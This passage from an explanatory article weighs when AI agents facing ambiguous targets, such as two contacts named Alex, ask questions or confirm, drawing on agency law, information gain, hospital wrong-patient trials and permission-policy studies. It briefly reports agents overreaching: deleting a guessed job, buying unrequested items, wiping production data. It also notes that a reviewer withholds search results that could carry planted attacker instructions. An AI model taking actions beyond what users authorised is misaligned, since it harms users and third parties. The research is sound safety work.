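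*European Asian Bank v Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), a dispute over a letter of credit, limited this protection. The Court of Appeal held that the agent's reading must be reasonable in the circumstances. If the ambiguity is plain from the order itself and there is time, the agent may have to ask first, especially when modern communications make asking easy. In the cost rule, *c* is much lower for a telephone call than for a letter to Mauritius.

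"Send Alex the plan" isn't plainly ambiguous when the user types it, but an agent that has found two people called Alex can no longer treat it as clear. A human agent would then have good reason to ask, because they could be liable for any loss a wrong guess caused. An AI agent can't be made to pay, so the legal cases on human agents are a better guide to when asking is reasonable than to who should bear the loss.

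### How many questions are worthwhile

Frequent questions take time to answer and may also hold up the task until the user replies. Gulati and colleagues cite earlier research on office work showing that interruptions are more disruptive at some moments than at others, and that people need time to recover from them. Users who see the same question before every email may also stop reading it, which raises *e*, the chance of a wrong answer. After answering "yes" a hundred times, a user may well do so again without noticing that the question names the wrong Alex.

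However, a mistake can harm people other than the user. If the agent sends Kumar a document about Chen's salary, Chen bears much of the harm and never had the chance to answer a clarifying question. An agent that counts only the user's convenience will set *L* too low and ask too rarely. The benchmarks also suggest that agents ask few questions to begin with, so they could ask more when the stakes are high.

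In Babu and Indukuri's tests, the confidence gate held back from acting about 2.6 times for each wrong action it prevented. If users always answered correctly, the gate would be worthwhile whenever a mistake was more than 2.6 times as bad as having to answer a question. But if an agent chose the wrong target in only 2.5% of instructions and the gate still asked about two-thirds of all instructions, users would answer about 27 questions for each mistake prevented. Using the values given above for how bad mistakes and questions are, the gate would be worth having for confidential emails in both cases, but not for opening files in either.

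## What to ask and what to check before acting

A question helps an agent choose a target only if different candidates would lead to different answers. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the launch plan, and a search of the shared drive returns four documents:

| Document | Owner | Last edited | Folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chen | March | Launch |
| 2 | Chen | April | Launch |
| 3 | Kumar | April | Launch |
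| 4 | Kumar | May | Archive |

Asking who owns the plan would cut the list of four candidates in half. Asking "Is it about the launch?" would not narrow the list, because all four are.

### The question that narrows the list most

Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, allows an agent to compare questions. If candidate *i* has probability *pᵢ*, the entropy in bits is:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

When an instruction could refer to any of four equally likely documents, the entropy is 2 bits. With two it is 1 bit, and with only one it is 0. The expected gain from a question is the entropy before asking minus the average entropy after the answer, weighted by the probability of each answer. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025) uses this gain to decide which part of a database request to clarify first.

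If the four documents are equally likely, the three attributes compare like this:

- **Owner.** Either answer leaves two documents, or 1 bit, so the gain is 1 bit.
- **Month.** "April" has a probability of 1/2 and leaves two documents. "March" and "May" each leave one. On average 0.5 bits remain, so the gain is 1.5 bits.
- **Folder.** "Launch" has a probability of 3/4 and leaves three documents, or 1.58 bits. "Archive" leaves one. On average 1.19 bits remain, so the gain is 0.81 bits.

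The month is therefore the best attribute to ask about. The next table adds two other questions, and a second case in which the conversation has made document 2 the favourite, at 70%, with the others at 10% each:

| Question | Gain, all equally likely | Gain, document 2 the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Which folder is it in? | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Is it document 2? | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Who owns it? | 1.00 | 0.72 |
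| Which month was the last edit? | 1.50 | 0.92 |
| Which of these four? | 2.00 | 1.36 |

Asking the user to confirm a single guess works poorly when no candidate is much more likely than the others. When one candidate is much more likely, it works better than asking about the owner and almost as well as asking about the month.

These figures assume that the user knows the answer. If users remember the month only half the time, whichever document they mean, the expected gain from asking about it falls to 0.75 bits and the owner becomes the better attribute to ask about. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) prompts a model to prefer specific, answerable and informative questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that success on software tasks levelled off as models asked more questions, while the share of questions that users could answer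 fell.

Entropy also doesn't account for how bad each mistake would be. If document 4 is the only copy of a signed agreement, asking about the folder may be best, because the answer "Launch" would rule that document out.

Some systems must predict how users would answer a question. *CLAIM* (2026) simulates a reply to each possible question and measures how much the reply reduces disagreement among several models' answers. In *Resolving Ambiguity in Composed Image Retrieval via Calibrated Interaction* (2026), a model predicts, for each picture, what a user who wanted it would say. An agent choosing among files can often skip this step because the records already list each file's owner, date and folder.

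### Open questions, lists and best guesses

The agent could ask "Which one?", list the four documents, or ask "The one Chen edited in April?" The user may answer "Which one?" with something as ambiguous as the instruction ("the old one"), and a "no" to the question about Chen leaves three documents to choose from.

*Choose, Don't Label* (2026) compared two ways of finding out which computer program a user wanted. Participants either picked from several answers or typed the output they expected for a given input. They were 38% more accurate with multiple choice and slightly faster overall. In two sets of image tasks, they were more accurate with multiple choice but took slightly longer.

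Survey researchers have found drawbacks to both open questions and lists of options. Open questions take more time and effort because people have to find the words and type them, as *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025) notes. But according to *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025), the choice and order of options can steer people away from the correct answer, and a long list can be more of a burden than an open question.

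None of this research had people choose among contacts or files, so it supports only a rough rule. The agent can show a short list when four documents match, or ask a yes-or-no question when one is much more likely than the rest. If sixty match, it should ask about an attribute first. Any list also needs a "none of these" option, because the search may have missed the right document.

Answering a clarifying question can make users less watchful. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who answered such questions felt better understood and reported less need to double-check the result, but they didn't rate the responses as significantly more useful. A user who has just told the agent which plan to send may pay less attention to who will receive it.

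### Why "Proceed?" catches few wrong targets

Suppose the agent has taken "Alex" to mean Kumar and asks, "Email Alex about the launch. Proceed?" Even a user who reads carefully will say yes whether they meant Kumar or Chen, so the answer gives the agent no information about the intended recipient. The prompt can still stop an email that the user didn't want to send at all.

A useful confirmation prompt shows the agent's choice and what distinguishes it from the alternatives, such as "Email Alex Kumar, customer success, with the plan Chen edited in April?" The harness should take these details from the identifier's record. If the model writes "Alex Chen" but addresses the call to 3378, a prompt that repeats the model's words will hide the mistake. A deletion prompt should also show the property that makes the user think deleting is safe. For example, "Delete Drafts (12 files)?" would surprise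 a user who believes the folder is empty.

Even a well-designed prompt works only if the user reads it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. The prompts therefore rarely stop an action, but users could still be reading them carefully, since careful users would approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. The figure can't be used to work out how many approved actions were mistakes, or how many of those mistakes had a wrong target.

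Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the approval rate was 97%, but that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. People do push back on some requests, although a plan is more open to suggestions than a single command.

In a more direct test described in the same post, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer, which Anthropic was making the default, blocked 89% of the same commands.

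The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users might do better. But the commands were obviously dangerous, while an email to the wrong Alex looks like any other email. The test shows that people miss things in a long series of prompts, but it didn't measure how often they miss a wrong target.

### Wrong-patient orders in hospitals

Hospitals have tested confirmation prompts against real wrong-target actions, in which a clinician orders a drug or a test in the wrong patient's record.

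Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, detected these errors by searching the ordering system's records for cases where a clinician placed an order, cancelled it within ten minutes, and placed it for a different patient within the next ten. The researchers checked 223 such cases with the clinicians and confirmed 170 (76%) as wrong-patient orders. They estimated that four hospitals had 5,246 of these orders in 2009. Columbia University's *Our Impact* gives the rate as 58 per 100,000 orders.

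The researchers then randomly assigned clinicians to three groups. The trial covered 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions:

| Check | What the clinician had to do | Change in the odds of an error |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing extra | – |
| Alert | Read the patient's name, gender and age, then click once | 16% lower |
| Re-entry | Type the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen opened | 40% lower |

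Both effects were statistically significant. Re-entry probably did better because clinicians can't type a patient's details without thinking about who the patient is.

A later study measured how much time such checks take. In *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015) tested a confirmation box with a compulsory 2.5-second delay in five emergency departments. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30% immediately and were still 24.8% lower after two years, so clinicians hadn't entirely stopped paying attention. The study wasn't randomised, but a comparison with other hospital patients gave a similar result. Doctors looked at each box for an average of 4.2 seconds, and it took nearly 1,300 boxes, or 1.5 hours, to prevent one error.

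Later research found a method that requires less effort. *Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records Reduces Errors, Improves Patient Safety*, from the US government's health research agency, AHRQ, describes a randomised trial of patient photographs. A photo in a banner at the top of the record reduced errors about as well as a photo in a pop-up that clinicians had to click. Adding the pop-up to the banner brought no significant further benefit.

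Restricting clinicians to one open record at a time, another seemingly sensible safeguard, didn't reduce wrong-patient orders in a randomised trial with 12.1 million orders. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial.

The studies that used the cancel-and-reorder pattern count only mistakes that clinicians noticed and corrected themselves. If a check made clinicians more confident and so less likely to notice a mistake afterwards, the count would fall, which would look like an improvement.

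The results apply only partly to agents. Spector and colleagues report that interruptions caused 80.6% of the wrong-patient errors and clicks on a neighbouring name caused 10.6%. These clinicians knew which patient they meant but had lost track, so a reminder could help them correct the error. Likewise, a user who meant Alex Chen should notice the mistake on seeing Kumar's full name and department. But when an agent chooses between two versions of a plan, the user may not know which version they need, and showing the title won't help.

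Re-entry also needs adapting. An agent could ask the user to type the recipient's surname before it shows its own choice, and then compare the two. If the prompt already contains "Kumar", a hurried user can copy it.

Agents may also make more mistakes than clinicians, which would make each check more worthwhile. Reducing 58 errors per 100,000 orders by 40% prevents 23 errors. At the hypothetical office's error rate of 2.5%, a 40% reduction would prevent 1,000 errors per 100,000.

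### Rules that users write in advance

Instead of answering prompts one at a time, users could set standing rules, such as never letting an agent spend money. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such rules with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 scripted actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

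The first group approved or denied every action. In the second, a model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group set "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Standing rules |
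|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when the user was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The standing rules gave the weakest protection, although only their difference from approving every action remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. When asked, participants approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under the rules.

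It's unclear why people approved so many actions. Those who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, so those who did see them may have been more willing to say yes from the start. Some of the overreach may also have been welcome. When the agent offered to call the airport to confirm a flight, 88% of the people who reviewed every action agreed. No real money or data was at stake.

The experiment didn't include cases where the agent takes a permitted action on the wrong target, and rules this broad couldn't catch them. "Allow" lets the agent email either Alex, and "never" blocks both. "Ask" helps only if the prompt shows which Alex the agent has chosen. Yan also built software to apply such rules to real tools, but it classifies each tool by its description and doesn't inspect individual calls, so it can't distinguish an email to Chen from one to Kumar.

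Narrower rules could be more effective. Yan suggests allowing messages to recipients the user has repeatedly approved and asking about new recipients. This would catch an email to a stranger called Alex, but not one to Kumar if the user had already approved him for other messages.

### Safeguards that need no question

Some safeguards work even when nobody reads a confirmation prompt. The strongest is a credential that works in only one environment. An agent with a staging-only key can't delete production data, even if it misunderstands an instruction, and such a key would have prevented the loss at PocketOS. But it doesn't help when the agent has to choose between two databases in staging.

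Identifiers can also include the name of their environment. If every production database has a name beginning with "prod-", the harness can reject any such name during a staging task without relying on the model to notice. Hospitals also build checks into identifiers. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes US guidance that recommends a check digit in record numbers. A check digit exposes many typing errors, but not a correctly typed number for the wrong person.

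More distinctive names also help people and software choose correctly from a list. Hospitals often registered newborns under names such as "Babygirl Jackson" and "Babygirl Johnson". When one intensive care unit switched to names based on the mother's first name, such as "Wendysgirl Jackson", the odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36%, according to Columbia University. The study compared orders before and after the switch, so other changes may have contributed. An office could likewise rename three files that are all called "Launch plan".

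A preview shows what an action will affect before the agent carries it out. For a deletion, it might list the files, their owners and the total number of files. Software can also act on a preview. In Claude Code's auto mode, the automated reviewer sees which code changes would be lost before it allows a command that could discard them. It also checks whether the destination for uploaded code is public or private.

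The automated reviewer can catch some cases where the agent guesses its target. In an example from Anthropic, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode is designed to block this, because the job may not be the one the user meant and may belong to somebody else.

But the reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not its search results, so it can't check whether the agent found a job's identifier or made it up. Anthropic withholds the search results because they can contain instructions planted by an attacker. In tests, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, and blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones.

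Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. The agent can move a file to the trash for 30 days or, as Yan suggests, show a short countdown during which the user can cancel. A user who is asleep can't respond to a ten-second countdown, so overnight work needs the longer delay.

A record of why the agent chose a target makes mistakes easier to find and correct. Each time the agent matches a phrase to a target, the software running it could save the user's words, the search results, the chosen identifier and the evidence for choosing it over the next-best candidate. It should save the search results directly, since the model's later account of its reasons may be wrong. Suppose the user meant Chen and the agent chose Kumar. If Chen was missing from the search results, the developer needs to fix the search, but if she was among them, a better search won't help.

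### Wording an instruction

Users can prevent many actions on the wrong target by adding a detail that fits only one candidate. "Email Alex Chen" is better than "email Alex", and "delete the launch plan Kumar last edited in May" is better than "delete the old plan". A link or a menu selection is better still, because the agent no longer has to interpret a name. For a repeated task, "whoever is account manager that day" makes it clear that the user means whoever holds the role when the task runs, not the person who holds it now.

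When requesting a deletion, users can include the condition they are relying on: "Delete Drafts if it's empty. Otherwise, tell me what's in it." They can also ask the agent to list the matches before it acts. Adding "ask if you're unsure" is less reliable, since agents with permission to ask have often guessed anyway.

The extra words take time on every instruction, including the many that the agent would have got right without them. Suppose adding a surname takes two seconds and prevents every mistake, and the agent would otherwise choose the wrong target once in every 40 instructions. The user then spends 80 seconds typing for each mistake prevented. Finding and pasting a link might take 20 seconds, or about 13 minutes per mistake prevented. That is reasonable for a confidential document but excessive for a file the user only wants to open.

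Users also can't always tell which detail the agent needs. Someone who writes "the April plan" may not know that there are two.
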